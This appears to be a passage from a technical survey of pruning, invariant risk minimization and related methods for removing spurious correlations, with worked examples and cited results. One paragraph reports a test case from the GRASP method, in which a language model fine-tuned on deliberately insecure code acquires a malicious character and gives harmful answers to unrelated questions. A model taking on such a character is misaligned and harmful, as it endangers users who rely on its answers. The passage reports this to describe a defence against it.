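When the same core feature is combined with ten weak spurious features, each agreeing with the label 65% of the time, the core feature gets a weight of 0.59 and each weak one gets 0.09. Pruning removes the weak features one by one and keeps the core feature, as the filter claim predicts. The benefit is small because the weak features could outweigh the core one only when at least nine of the ten pointed the other way. In conditions where the weak features carry no information about the label, removing them raises accuracy from 89.1% to 90.0%.

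Finally, suppose that the ten weak features are genuine, so their links to the label hold everywhere. The training data have the same statistics as before, so the weights are identical. Pruning removes the same ten features, but now accuracy in use falls from 90.8% to 90.0%.

| Features beside the 90% core feature | Weight of the core feature | Weight of each other feature | What pruning removes first | Training accuracy, before and after | Accuracy in use, before and after |
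|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One spurious, 95% | 0.32 | 0.67 | The core feature | 95%, 95% | 50%, 50% |
| Ten spurious, 65% each | 0.59 | 0.09 | The ten spurious features | 90.8%, 90.0% | 89.1%, 90.0% |
| Ten genuine, 65% each | 0.59 | 0.09 | The ten genuine features | 90.8%, 90.0% | 90.8%, 90.0% |

"In use" means conditions in which any spurious feature agrees with the label half the time. The weights in the last two rows are identical, so no rule based only on the weights or the training loss could separate the two cases. This is a problem for the premise that spurious associations leave a distinct mark in the weights.

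The coloured digits in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) come close to the first case in a real network. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues labelled handwritten digits by whether they were below five, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. They coloured the images red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in another. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments, but 17.1% on a test set where the colour matched only 10% of the time. With 85% as the average match, the formula above gives the shape a weight of 0.29 and the colour 0.60, so a linear model with these two features would lose the shape first.

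Another example of theirs shows what information the weights leave out. A quantity $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1 .$$

Least squares on both inputs gives $X_1$ the coefficient $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the coefficient $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. In an environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$ these are 0.09 and 0.91, and with $\sigma^2 = 20$ they are 0.05 and 0.95. Magnitude pruning would therefore delete $X_1$, the cause, in both environments. A regression on $X_1$ alone has a coefficient of exactly 1 in both, while the coefficients of every regression that uses $X_2$ change between them. Comparing the two environments reveals this instability, which the size of the weights from either one does not show.

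### A mask chosen to lower the training error

Instead of choosing a mask by weight size, a method could search for the mask that gives the lowest training error. In *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) examined what such a search would keep.

In their example, the label is again $+1$ or $-1$. One core feature always equals the label, and each of $D$ spurious features equals it with probability $p^e$, independently of the others. This probability is above one half in the training environment and exactly one half in the test environment. A linear classifier trained for a limited time $t$ has weight $w_{inv}$ on the core feature and weight $w_{sp,i}$ on spurious feature $i$. A random mask then keeps the core weight with probability $\pi_{inv}$ and spurious weight $i$ with probability $\pi_{sp,i}$. The search adjusts these probabilities,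 together called $\pi$, while the weights stay fixed.

Write $r = 2p^e - 1$ for the correlation of each spurious feature with the label, and $\alpha_i$ for the ratio $w_{sp,i}/w_{inv}$ at the end of training. Park and colleagues' first theorem bounds the error rate $\ell^e(\pi)$ in the training environment:

$$\ell^e(\pi) \le 2e^{-2M^2/(1+4S)}, \qquad M = \pi_{inv} + r\sum_i \alpha_i\,\pi_{sp,i}, \qquad S = \sum_i \alpha_i^2 .$$

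In the test environment $r$ is zero, so the spurious term drops out of $M$ and leaves only $\pi_{inv}$:

$$\ell^e(\pi) \le 2e^{-2\pi_{inv}^2/(1+4S)} .$$

Raising the probability of keeping any weight, core or spurious, lowers the training bound, but only raising $\pi_{inv}$, the probability for core weights, lowers the test bound. A search guided by the training bound would therefore keep both kinds of weight, and pruning for sparsity need not remove the spurious ones first.

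The argument requires $\alpha_i$ to be positive, which depends on training time being limited. With unlimited data and time, the core weight grows without bound and each spurious weight settles at $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p^e}{1-p^e}$, so the ratio falls to zero and the two bounds meet. But the ratio falls extremely slowly when the association is strong. Once the spurious weights have settled, $e^{w_{inv}}$ grows at a rate of $[4p^e(1-p^e)]^{D/2}$ per unit of training time. For 15 spurious features, this rate is 0.74 when $p^e = 0.6$ and about 0.000004 when $p^e = 0.95$. In the second case, the spurious features already classify nearly all the examples correctly, which leaves hardly any error from which to learn the core feature.

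Park and colleagues also trained such a classifier with 15 spurious features for 500 epochs. As $p^e$ rose from 0.6 to 0.99, the average spurious weight grew to about the size of the core weight. A second theorem shows that adding enough bias-conflicting examples closes the gap between the bounds.

The gap they call unavoidable is between two upper bounds, and the errors themselves can be equal. With one spurious feature that has half the weight of the core feature, $p^e = 0.95$, and no pruning, the training bound is 0.24 and the test bound is 0.74. The actual error is zero in both environments, because the core feature is always right and always outweighs the spurious one. The test bound is also uninformative once $S$ exceeds about 0.47, because it is then above 1 even if the core weight is certain to survive. Fifteen spurious weights as large as the core one would put the bound at 1.94.

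The theorem also does not cover magnitude pruning. In this example, a core feature that is never wrong usually gets the largest weight, and in that case a loop that deletes the smallest weights would start with the spurious features. The result supports only the narrower claims that training error gives no reason to drop a spurious feature that still helps predict the training labels, and that in a strongly biased data set the weights can become too similar in size to show which features are spurious.

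### Simple features and small networks

The worked example treats every feature as equally easy to learn. But in images, a patch of green is easier to detect than the outline of a cow, which is a second reason to expect shortcuts to outlast core features.

Arjovsky and colleagues make the argument in a dialogue between two students at the end of their paper. A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples in many ways, and standard training tends to find the solution with the smallest capacity. Spurious associations are often simpler to detect than what the network is meant to recognize, so low-capacity solutions tend to rely on them.

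One of the students gives an example with two inputs, a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$. The label is a million times the component of $X_1$ along some direction. $X_2$ is the label multiplied by a million and by a further factor that differs between environments. A linear model needs weights of total length $10^6$ to predict the label from $X_1$, but only $10^{-6}$ or less to predict it from $X_2$. Training that favors small weights will therefore favor using the effect, although only the rule based on the cause is stable.

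Capacity in this example is the size of the weights, whereas pruning limits their number. A shortcut could use little capacity by one measure and a lot by the other, as with a background rule that puts small weights on thousands of pixels, so the example does not automatically apply to pruning. But the students do raise a difficulty that applies to any restriction. A model that is too small for the core relation cannot learn it, however many shortcuts are removed. For example, if $Y = X^2$ and $X$ is symmetric around zero, the only linear rule that is stable across environments predicts zero every time.

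Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, replace the intuition with a theory of a two-layer network. Each input is a sum $x = v_c + v_s + \xi$ of a core feature, a spurious feature and noise. Very early in training, the contribution of each feature to the output grows in proportion to the training time and to

$$\lVert v_c \rVert^2\, \frac{n_c}{n} \quad\text{(core)}, \qquad \lVert v_s \rVert^2\, \frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n} \quad\text{(spurious)} .$$

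Here $n_c$ is the number of examples in class $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples with the spurious feature in class $c$ and in the other class. With two equal classes and a 95% match, the fractions are 0.50 and 0.45, so the spurious feature takes the lead if its magnitude $\lVert v_s \rVert$ is only about 5.5% greater than the core feature's.

A second theorem concerns a slightly later stage. Let a feature's noise-to-signal ratio be the spread of its noise divided by its magnitude, written $R_s$ for the spurious feature and $R_c$ for the core feature. If the classes are balanced and the bias-conflicting groups are small, the core feature's contribution to the output on a typical example is at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$. When $R_s$ is much smaller than $R_c$, this bound is close to zero, even if the core feature is the better predictor. In an experiment on coloured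 digits with LeNet-5, a small image network, the output depended almost entirely on colour up to the second epoch.

Yang and colleagues did not study pruning, but the timing of shortcut learning matters for a pruning loop that rewinds to a point shortly after training starts. If a clean shortcut already dominates the output at that point, every round begins with a network that relies mainly on the shortcut. The theory covers only early training, and it describes contributions to the output, not the size of individual weights. It makes early removal of a strong, clean shortcut unlikely but does not rule it out.

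### When pruning should work

The argument for the filter claim applies the second row of the table on a larger scale. Park and colleagues conjecture that pruning may help by reducing the effective number of spurious features, since earlier research had linked failures in new conditions to spurious features with many dimensions. In a photograph of a bird, the background might contain hundreds of faint cues, such as the colour of the sky, the texture of the ground and the direction of the light. None would predict the label well alone, but together they could outweigh the features of the bird itself.

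The same formula shows how large the benefit could be. If a model has the 90% core feature and 100 spurious features that each agree with the label 65% of the time, the core feature gets a weight of 0.18 and each spurious feature gets 0.03. The combined model is right about 99.9% of the time in training, but only about 71% of the time in conditions where the spurious features carry no information. The loop removes all 100 spurious features before the core feature, and accuracy in those conditions rises to 90% when only the core feature is left.

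This is the strongest case for the filter claim, but training accuracy falls from 99.9% to 90%. Someone who prunes to save memory, and stops when accuracy on ordinary test data begins to drop, would stop long before the spurious features were gone. To continue, they would need a reason to believe that the lost accuracy had come from spurious features. If the 100 features were genuine, the same pruning and retraining would have discarded a nearly perfect model.

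The calculation also assumes that the faint cues are independent given the label. Cues from one background usually are not, because a lake produces blue pixels, ripples and reflections together. In the extreme case, the 95% spurious feature appears as ten identical copies beside the 90% core feature. If training starts from zero weights, the copies split a total weight of 0.67 equally, about 0.07 each. The core feature has a weight of 0.32, so the loop deletes copies first.

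After each deletion, retraining divides the same total weight among fewer copies. When two copies are left, each has a weight of 0.34, more than the core feature's 0.32, so the loop deletes the core feature next. Repeated pruning does worse here than a single cut of the ten smallest weights at the start, which would have deleted every copy and kept the core feature.

A spurious association spread over many weights is a good target for magnitude pruning only when its pieces carry separate information. In real images, the pieces may well carry separate information in some cases and not in others, and the small size of the individual weights at the start doesn't show which case is present.

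### Methods that suppress the strongest component

Several recent methods for removing spurious associations weaken whatever is strongest in a trained network, by some measure, whereas magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. The success of these methods is indirect evidence about where spurious associations are located in the network.

The first, GRASP, comes from *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, the source of the theorem on recovering a spurious factor from weight changes. One test case is a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code. The training examples came from a prompt that asked for hidden vulnerabilities like those a malicious programmer might write. The model learns the malicious character along with the coding task, and then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.

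The theorem rests on a difference in shape between the two things the model learns. The malicious character pushes every weight matrix in one consistent direction, because it is present in every example. The coding task has many parts, such as database attacks and hard-coded passwords, which push in many directions. A singular value decomposition splits the change in a weight matrix into patterns of decreasing strength, each of which links one input direction $v$ to one output direction $u$. Let $u_1, v_1$ be the strongest pair and $u_S, v_S$ the directions of the spurious factor. Then

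$$|u_1^\top u_S|\,|v_1^\top v_S| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2m}{a\sqrt{d}} - O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{a\sqrt{N}}\right),$$

where $a$ is the average strength of the spurious push, $m$ the size of the average push from the task, $d$ the number of directions over which the task spreads, $\tau$ the variation between examples, and $N$ their number. A left-hand side of 1 would mean a perfect match. The match is good if the spurious push is much stronger than the task's, which the theorem assumes.

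The procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. Find the strongest pair $u, v$ in the change to each weight matrix, store it, and discard the fine-tuned model.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, but subtract from every gradient $g$ its component along that pair, $\langle g, uv^\top \rangle\, uv^\top$.

The last step keeps what the original model had already learned along those directions and blocks only further learning there. On a coding model with 32 billion weights, ordinary fine-tuning led to harmful answers 59.1% of the time, compared with 0.0% with GRASP. The model scored 92.3% on the coding task with GRASP and 93.9% without it. When the direction was located from labelled examples instead, the rate of harmful answers rose to 9.8% after a second epoch, as the model encoded the same character along other directions.

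The effect was smaller on human-written text. The team fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from posts with a right-wing slant. The probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.397 with GRASP. The team chose all its data sets because the theorem's assumptions plausibly held for them, so the results show that dominant spurious factors exist but don't measure how common they are.

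Magnitude pruning does not necessarily preserve such a factor, because a strong direction can consist of small weights. If a pattern of strength 1 spreads evenly over a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, each of its million entries is only 0.001. Fine-tuning also adds this pattern to existing weights, and a weight's final size depends mostly on its value before fine-tuning. Magnitude pruning might therefore damage the strongest direction or leave it intact, for reasons unrelated to its strength.

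Dwivedi, Kalagond and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Internal Alignment Flows for Robust Learning Under Spurious Correlations*, act on individual weights, in the last layer of an image network. Their method, Alignment-Gated Suppression, gives the link from feature $j$ to class $k$ the score

$$e_{jk}(x) = -\,p_k(x)\, W_{jk}\, \phi_j(x),$$

where $\phi_j(x)$ is the feature's activity on image $x$, $W_{jk}$ the weight of the link, and $p_k(x)$ the probability that the network assigns to the class. A strongly negative score means that the link gives strong support to a confident prediction. The method averages the scores over images of each class and keeps a running average as training proceeds. After five epochs, it begins to shrink the 20% of links with the most negative scores in each class, by about 5% at every training step. The other links shrink by 0.25%.

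Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 63.7% with ordinary training to 80.9%, and average accuracy from 94.1% to 97.4%. On the bias-conflicting images in CelebA, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 94.0%. Accuracy depended on how strength was measured. In a separate comparison on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 79.4% with the full method, 73.9% without the confidence term $p_k(x)$, and 70.1% with a score based on activity alone.

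Dwivedi and colleagues needed no group labels for training, but they generally chose between models by worst-group accuracy on held-out images, which requires those labels. The gain may have come from shrinking links that carried the background, as the method assumes, or shrinking the strongest links, whatever they carried, may have forced the network to rely on more features, including the bird.

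The third method changes a single weight per class. Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization with Single-Weight Fictitious Class Unlearning*, start with a trained network and a spurious feature that the user names, such as a water background. They copy the network and train a new last layer to recognize that feature as a class. They then score each last-layer connection in the copy by multiplying its activity by its gradient for that class and adjusting for how specific it is to that class. Finally, they edit the original network at the connection that scored highest.

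The edit replaces the weight $w_{ji}$ with

$$-\frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2 - w_{ji}^2 + 1}{w_{ji}},$$

or with a mixture of this value and the old one. The formula turns the boundary of the class at a right angle to its former position. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 93.2%, and on CelebA from 48.8% to 84.9%.

Hakemi and colleagues have shown that one unit tracks the background closely enough to offset its effect, but the shortcut may not have sat entirely in the edited weight. Suppose that the weights of a class have total length 1 and the chosen weight is 0.1. The formula sets it to $-19.9$, and even a mixture with only a tenth of the new value gives $-1.9$. The edit therefore gives the connection a strong effect in the opposite direction instead of deleting it, and this could cancel background evidence that reaches the class through many other weights. Hakemi and colleagues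 also set the mixture at the point where average and worst-group accuracy are closest, and finding that point requires knowing which images are bias-conflicting.

Together, the three methods suggest that spurious associations are not typically the weakest in a network. A shortcut that does serious damage seems to have a strong effect on the output, and a procedure that targets strong effects can reduce it. But each method measures strength differently, and none uses weight size alone, so they do not show the exact order in which magnitude pruning would remove the associations.

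Pruning the largest weights first wouldn't solve the problem either. In the worked example with ten weak spurious features, the core feature has the largest weight, so this rule would delete the only stable association in the model. Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their method, which can shrink core features when those features dominate the network's confident predictions.

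## What outside information pruning needs to find the core features

Pruning either the smallest or the largest weights can delete a core feature. No rule works in general if it uses only one pooled data set. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *ZIN*, starting from an example with coloured digits.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Every example has a label, a shape and a colour, each with two possible values. The data come from two environments of equal size, but nobody recorded which example came from which. Two different processes could have produced them:

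- The "shape world" is that of Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits. Shape is the core feature and matches the label 75% of the time in both environments. Colour matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- In the "colour world", colour is the core feature and matches the label 85% of the time in both environments. Shape matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

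Once the environments are pooled, the worlds look identical:

| Combination | Share of examples, shape world | Share of examples, colour world |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both match the label | 63.75% | 63.75% |
| Only shape matches | 11.25% | 11.25% |
| Only colour matches | 21.25% | 21.25% |
| Neither matches | 3.75% | 3.75% |

A pruning loop cannot behave differently in the two worlds. In a linear model, magnitude pruning deletes shape first in both, which is correct in the colour world but wrong in the shape world. Extra rounds don't help, because every round trains on the same data. Randomness doesn't help either. If a procedure keeps only shape with probability $q$, it is right with probability $q$ in the shape world and at most $1-q$ in the colour world, so in at least one of them it is right with probability at most $1/2$.

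Lin and colleagues built both worlds from images of handwritten digits and tested several methods on images where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Uses environment labels | Accuracy in the shape world | Accuracy in the colour world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
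| Ordinary training on the core feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL infers the environments using an ordinarily trained model. LfF gives extra weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. Each did poorly in one of the two worlds, and only the method that was given the environments did well in both.

The general theorem covers any data pooled from several environments, as long as the spurious features are related to the label. Lin and colleagues define invariant features as the direct causes of the label, because the link from causes to label stays the same when anything else in the system changes. They prove that a different process could always have generated the same pooled data, with a different set of invariant features that includes at least one feature that was spurious in the original process.

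A method can still succeed without environment labels if it makes an assumption that happens to be true. EIIL assumes that an ordinary model relies mostly on the spurious feature, which is true in the shape world. The filter claim assumes that spurious associations have small weights. The pooled data alone is not enough to check either assumption.

### Clues short of environment labels

Full environment labels are often unavailable, but many data sets record something else about each example, such as when or where someone collected it. Lin and colleagues call this extra information $Z$ and use it to search for a split of the data, $\rho(Z)$, in which the spurious features become unstable. Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the loss that remains when the best possible classifier predicts the label $Y$ from $X$. The extra information has to meet two conditions:

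$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every split } \rho,$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some split } \rho .$$

The first condition is that an example's group gives no further information about the label once the core features $X_v$ are known. The second is that every spurious feature $X_s^k$ has at least one split in which its link to the label varies. Together with some technical assumptions, these conditions are sufficient for the method to find exactly the core features, and the method fails without them. The proof covers a mask over features and an extension to linear combinations of features, but not features that a deep network learns.

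The first condition rules out some easy ways to form groups. Splitting the Waterbirds dataset into waterbirds and landbirds would make even the bird's shape look unstable, because the group would determine the label. Letting an algorithm freely assign training examples to groups also violates the condition.

In one experiment, Lin and colleagues tested their method on recognizing smiling in CelebA portraits, with gender as the spurious feature. They withheld gender from the method but supplied other annotations, such as age and eyeglasses. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as with ordinary training, and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimization with environments based on gender reached 75.0%. Annotations of other features can therefore help, though annotating the spurious feature itself helps more.

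### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) for data already divided into environments. They observe that researchers often discard this division. MNIST's handwritten digits, for instance, came from different writers under different conditions, but its makers shuffled them to make the training and test sets alike. Shuffling destroys the information about which patterns hold for every writer.

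IRM treats a model as a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, followed by a classifier $w$. The aim is a representation for which one classifier is the best choice in every environment at once. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the problem has two levels:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e .$$

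The outer level rewards accurate predictions. Without it, a representation that discarded the whole input could satisfy the inner level, since a constant guess can be equally good in every environment. The inner level excludes representations that contain unstable features, because the best use of such a feature differs between environments.

Solving the inner problem again at every step is impractical. An obvious substitute is to penalize the distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each environment, but this behaves badly. If the representation shrinks a spurious feature almost to zero, the best classifier enlarges its weight to compensate, so the penalty stays high until the feature is entirely gone. The practical version, IRMv1, treats the whole model as $\Phi$, multiplies its output by a dummy number $w$ fixed at 1, and penalizes the slope of the loss at that point:

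$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

If scaling the model's output up or down slightly would lower the loss in some environment, the model isn't optimal there, and the training objective adds a penalty. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy.

In the shape world, the label and both features take the values $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss is squared error. If a rule predicts $a$ times the colour, its slope in an environment where colour has correlation $r_e$ with the label is $2a(a - r_e)$. The correlations are 0.6 and 0.8, so the slope is zero in both environments only when $a = 0$. With $a = 0.7$, the best value for the pooled data, the two losses add up to 1.02 and the two squared slopes to 0.039. A rule that predicts 0.5 times the shape has a higher total loss, 1.50, but no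 penalty. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 12.5, the shape rule has a lower penalised loss than the colour rule for every value of $a$.

Rules that combine shape and colour also fail. In the shape world, every linear rule that uses colour has a nonzero slope in at least one environment, and in the colour world the same is true of every linear rule that uses shape. Environment labels therefore make it possible to tell which feature is core, which the pooled data did not.

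All this assumes that the core association is the same in every environment and that the spurious one varies among the environments available for training. If the core association varies too, IRM penalizes it as well. The number of environments also matters. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues show that a rule with weights $v$ is invariant exactly when

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every environment } e ,$$

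which is one equation per environment. With $d$ weights and $m$ environments, the solutions form a surface of roughly $d - m$ dimensions or more. Two environments were enough for two features in the example above, but they leave a great deal of freedom in a model with thousands.

### When the environments are too alike

IRMv1 detects a spurious association by how much it varies between environments, so the penalty is weak when the environments are similar. If colour matched the label 84% and 86% of the time in the shape world instead of 80% and 90%, the penalty on the colour rule with $a = 0.7$ would be 25 times smaller. The constant $\lambda$ would then have to exceed 300 for the shape rule to have a lower IRMv1 objective than the colour rule.

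Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, identify a related weakness. If the losses in all training environments add up to at most $\delta$, each squared slope is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how fast the slope can change. Any model with a low enough training loss therefore has a low penalty, whatever features it uses. A spurious feature can produce a loss this low if it predicts well in every training environment, which is more likely when the environments are alike.

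They also measured the effect in a regression with five core and five spurious inputs, where the correct weights were 1 for every core input and 0 for every spurious one. The environments differed in the scale of their noise. With scales of 0.2 and 2, IRMv1's mean squared error was 0.49 for the core weights and 0.21 for the spurious ones. With scales of 0.2 and 0.6, the errors rose to 1.42 and 0.69. The core error was then higher than the error of 1 that would result from setting every core weight to zero. A modified penalty, which exaggerates the differences between environments, lowered the errors only to 1.01 and 0.56.

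Results on text are more favourable. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trained classifiers to judge whether book reviews were helpful, sort news articles by topic, and tell thrillers from romances by their plots. They introduced spurious associations by inserting words that depended on the label, by letting a hidden factor influence both the label and the inserted words, or by selecting examples unevenly. In all nine combinations of task and type of association, IRM outperformed ordinary training by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points when the association was reversed at test time, but it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training set.

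IRM had no advantage when the two environments were identical, but even a small difference was often enough for it to begin discarding the shortcut, and accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. This looks more encouraging than what Yoshida and Slavakis found, but Grunenwald and colleagues left the language model DistilBERT unchanged and trained only a linear layer on its 768 outputs, usually with tens of thousands of examples. A model that small, unlike a full network, has little room to fit every example individually.

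They also tested a naturally occurring association between gender and profession in online biographies. For ten pairs of professions, they resampled the data so that gender matched the typical gender of the profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. When the association was reversed, average accuracy was 43.4% after ordinary training and 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for pairs with similar biographies, such as physicians and nurses, whose text offers fewer other clues to the profession.

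In another test, actors' names in film reviews served as cues to the reviewer's opinion. A strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%.

The spurious association varied among these environments because the team knew the shortcut and built the environments around it. Grunenwald and colleagues cite an earlier study in which IRM helped little when the environments were the text genres in MultiNLI. Someone who doesn't know the shortcut can use the data's sources as environments, but can't be sure that the association varies among them.

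### More weights than examples

IRM has another problem in large networks, which pruning can help with. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analyses a linear model with $d_{inv}$ core features, $d_s$ spurious features and $d_r$ features of pure noise. The core features generate the label. Each spurious feature is the label plus noise whose strength depends on the environment. A mask $\Phi$ selects features, and $\hat{L}(\Phi)$ is the lowest IRM loss, including the penalty, that a linear rule can reach with the selected features.

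Suppose that there are two environments with $n_1$ and $n_2$ training examples. If there are more features than examples, then

$$\hat{L}(\Phi_{all}) = 0 \le \hat{L}(\Phi_{inv}) ,$$

where $\Phi_{all}$ keeps everything and $\Phi_{inv}$ keeps only the core features. With that many weights, a linear rule can fit every training example exactly. Its error is zero in both environments, so no other classifier could do better in either and the penalty is zero too. This holds however the environments differ. If even the spurious and noise features outnumber the examples, that is, $d_s + d_r > n_1 + n_2$, a rule that ignores every core feature can also reach zero loss.

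The proposed remedy, SparseIRM, limits the number of features from the start of training:

$$\min_{v, \Phi} L(v, \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi \in \{0,1\}^d, \quad \lVert \Phi \rVert_1 \le K ,$$

where $v$ holds the weights and $K$ is the budget. A small budget prevents the model from fitting the examples one by one. A noise feature then takes up a place that a core feature could have used to reduce the error, and a spurious feature incurs the penalty. In a neural network, the method gives every weight a probability of being kept, samples a mask at each step, and adjusts the weights and probabilities together. Weights can therefore return after the method has left them out.

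Zhou and colleagues' Theorem 1 sets $K = d_{inv}$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the core features have a lower loss than any other selection within the budget, provided that each environment has more than

$$Q_1 + Q_2 \ln(d/\delta)$$

examples, where $d$ is the total number of features and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ do not depend on it. Because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of $d$, a large number of useless features would need little extra data. The assumptions are more demanding. Each core feature must explain at least a minimum share of the variation in the label, the noise in every spurious feature must differ between the environments by at least a fixed amount, and someone must know how many core features there are.

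Zhou and colleagues compared SparseIRM with MRM, a 2021 method that trains a dense network before searching for a mask. The experiments used the coloured digits of the shape world, and colour again matched the label in 10% of the test images. The expected accuracy of a model based on shape was at most about 75%. The networks had up to 640 units in each hidden layer.

| Method | 50,000 images, 160 units | 50,000 images, 640 units | 20,000 images, 160 units | 20,000 images, 640 units |
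|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.2% | 22.6% | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| Ordinary training with a sparsity limit | 20.2% | 23.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| IRMv1 | 68.5% | 60.2% | 62.4% | 36.8% |
| MRM with IRMv1 | 68.3% | 69.3% | 65.0% | 53.6% |
| SparseIRM with IRMv1 | 70.0% | 73.6% | 65.9% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary training without colour | 72.9% | 74.5% | 67.3% | 71.6% |

As the network grew, SparseIRM became more accurate, but IRMv1 became less accurate, especially with fewer images, as the theory predicts. In the second row, which matters most for the filter claim, limiting the number of weights had almost no effect when the training loss ignored the environments. Sparsity kept the invariance penalty effective in a large network, but the information about which feature to keep came from the environments.

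Zhou and colleagues tested whether the network's internal features still contained colour information by training a second classifier to predict colour from them. On digits coloured at random, this classifier was right 89.2% of the time with features from IRMv1, 83.4% with those from MRM, and 50.0% with those from SparseIRM, which is chance.

The theorem doesn't fully explain these results. The published algorithm has a target of keeping half the weights, which would leave the widest network with about 330,000 weights for 50,000 images. A linear model with that ratio of weights to examples could still fit every example exactly. The sparsity limit may have helped in another way, for example because sampling a new mask at each step makes individual images harder to memorize.

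### Why pruning after training may be too late

Zhou and colleagues argue that a mask chosen after dense training cannot recover a core feature that training has already dropped. A mask can only keep a weight or set it to zero, so if the trained weight $v_i$ is zero, $m_i v_i$ is zero for either value of $m_i$. Magnitude pruning would make the loss permanent, since it would remove that weight in the first round. Rewinding restores the starting values of surviving weights, but not connections that the mask has deleted.

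The extreme form of the argument holds only if dense training ignores the core features completely. The theory shows only that such a model can reach zero loss. Other models can too, including ones that use every feature, and Zhou and colleagues do not prove that training would produce the worst of them. MRM's results on the coloured digits suggest that dense training usually kept some information about shape. With 50,000 images and 640 units, MRM was 9.1 points more accurate than IRMv1 without a mask. The argument is stronger for a wide network trained on few images, where MRM did badly.

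Pruning loops such as AC/DC and RigL let removed weights return, so removal isn't permanent. But they choose which weights to restore or keep by the ordinary training loss or the size of the weights. A core feature would return only if it reduced the training loss, and a shortcut that already fits the training data well leaves little loss to reduce.

### A corrected proof and a faster loop

In *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, Du and Banerjee (2025) found an error in the proof of Zhou and colleagues' theorem. One step applies a formula for the whole population to a quantity measured on the training sample. The formula is generally false for a finite sample when the selected features omit part of what determines the label, so the proof is missing a term.

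Their corrected theorem allows any number of environments, $|E|$, and lets spurious features differ in how strongly they follow the label. The core features have the lowest loss among all selections of at most $d_{inv}$ features, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if each environment has at least on the order of

$$\text{poly}(d_{inv}) \, \log\frac{|E|\, d}{\delta}$$

examples. The data requirement is still logarithmic in the total number of features. Du and Banerjee also show that ordinary training cannot isolate the core features in this model, with or without a sparsity limit, even with unlimited data. Each spurious feature is the label plus noise, so it helps to predict the label however much data there is.

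The theorem identifies the right answer but offers no quick way to find it. Someone would have to compare every possible selection of features, and there are about $3 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose 10 features from 512. Du and Banerjee therefore analyse a faster procedure, iterative hard thresholding. Each step moves the weights $v$ a short distance in the direction that lowers the IRMv1 loss $\hat{L}$, keeps the $s$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

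$$v^{t+1} = \text{proj}_s\big(v^t - \eta \nabla \hat{L}(v^t)\big) .$$

This method re-sparsifies the weights by magnitude at every step, choosing a new mask each time. Unlike plain pruning, it uses a loss that contains information about the environments. Du and Banerjee prove that, given enough data, the resulting weights are within a bounded distance of the best weights that use only core features. This is weaker than a guarantee that the method selects exactly the right features, and $s$ may have to be larger than the true number of core features.

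Both results are for linear models. In practice, Du and Banerjee apply the method to the last layer of a deep network, whose inputs are features that the earlier layers compute. If one of those features combines information about a bird and its background, a mask over the last layer can only keep or remove the whole feature.

The extra computation is small: on images that joined a photograph to a handwritten digit, hard thresholding added 4% to ordinary training time, and SparseIRM's search over the whole network added 23%. Sparsity without environments again did not improve accuracy, which was 44.8% compared with 44.9% for ordinary training. Neither sparse version of IRM outperformed the other in every experiment.

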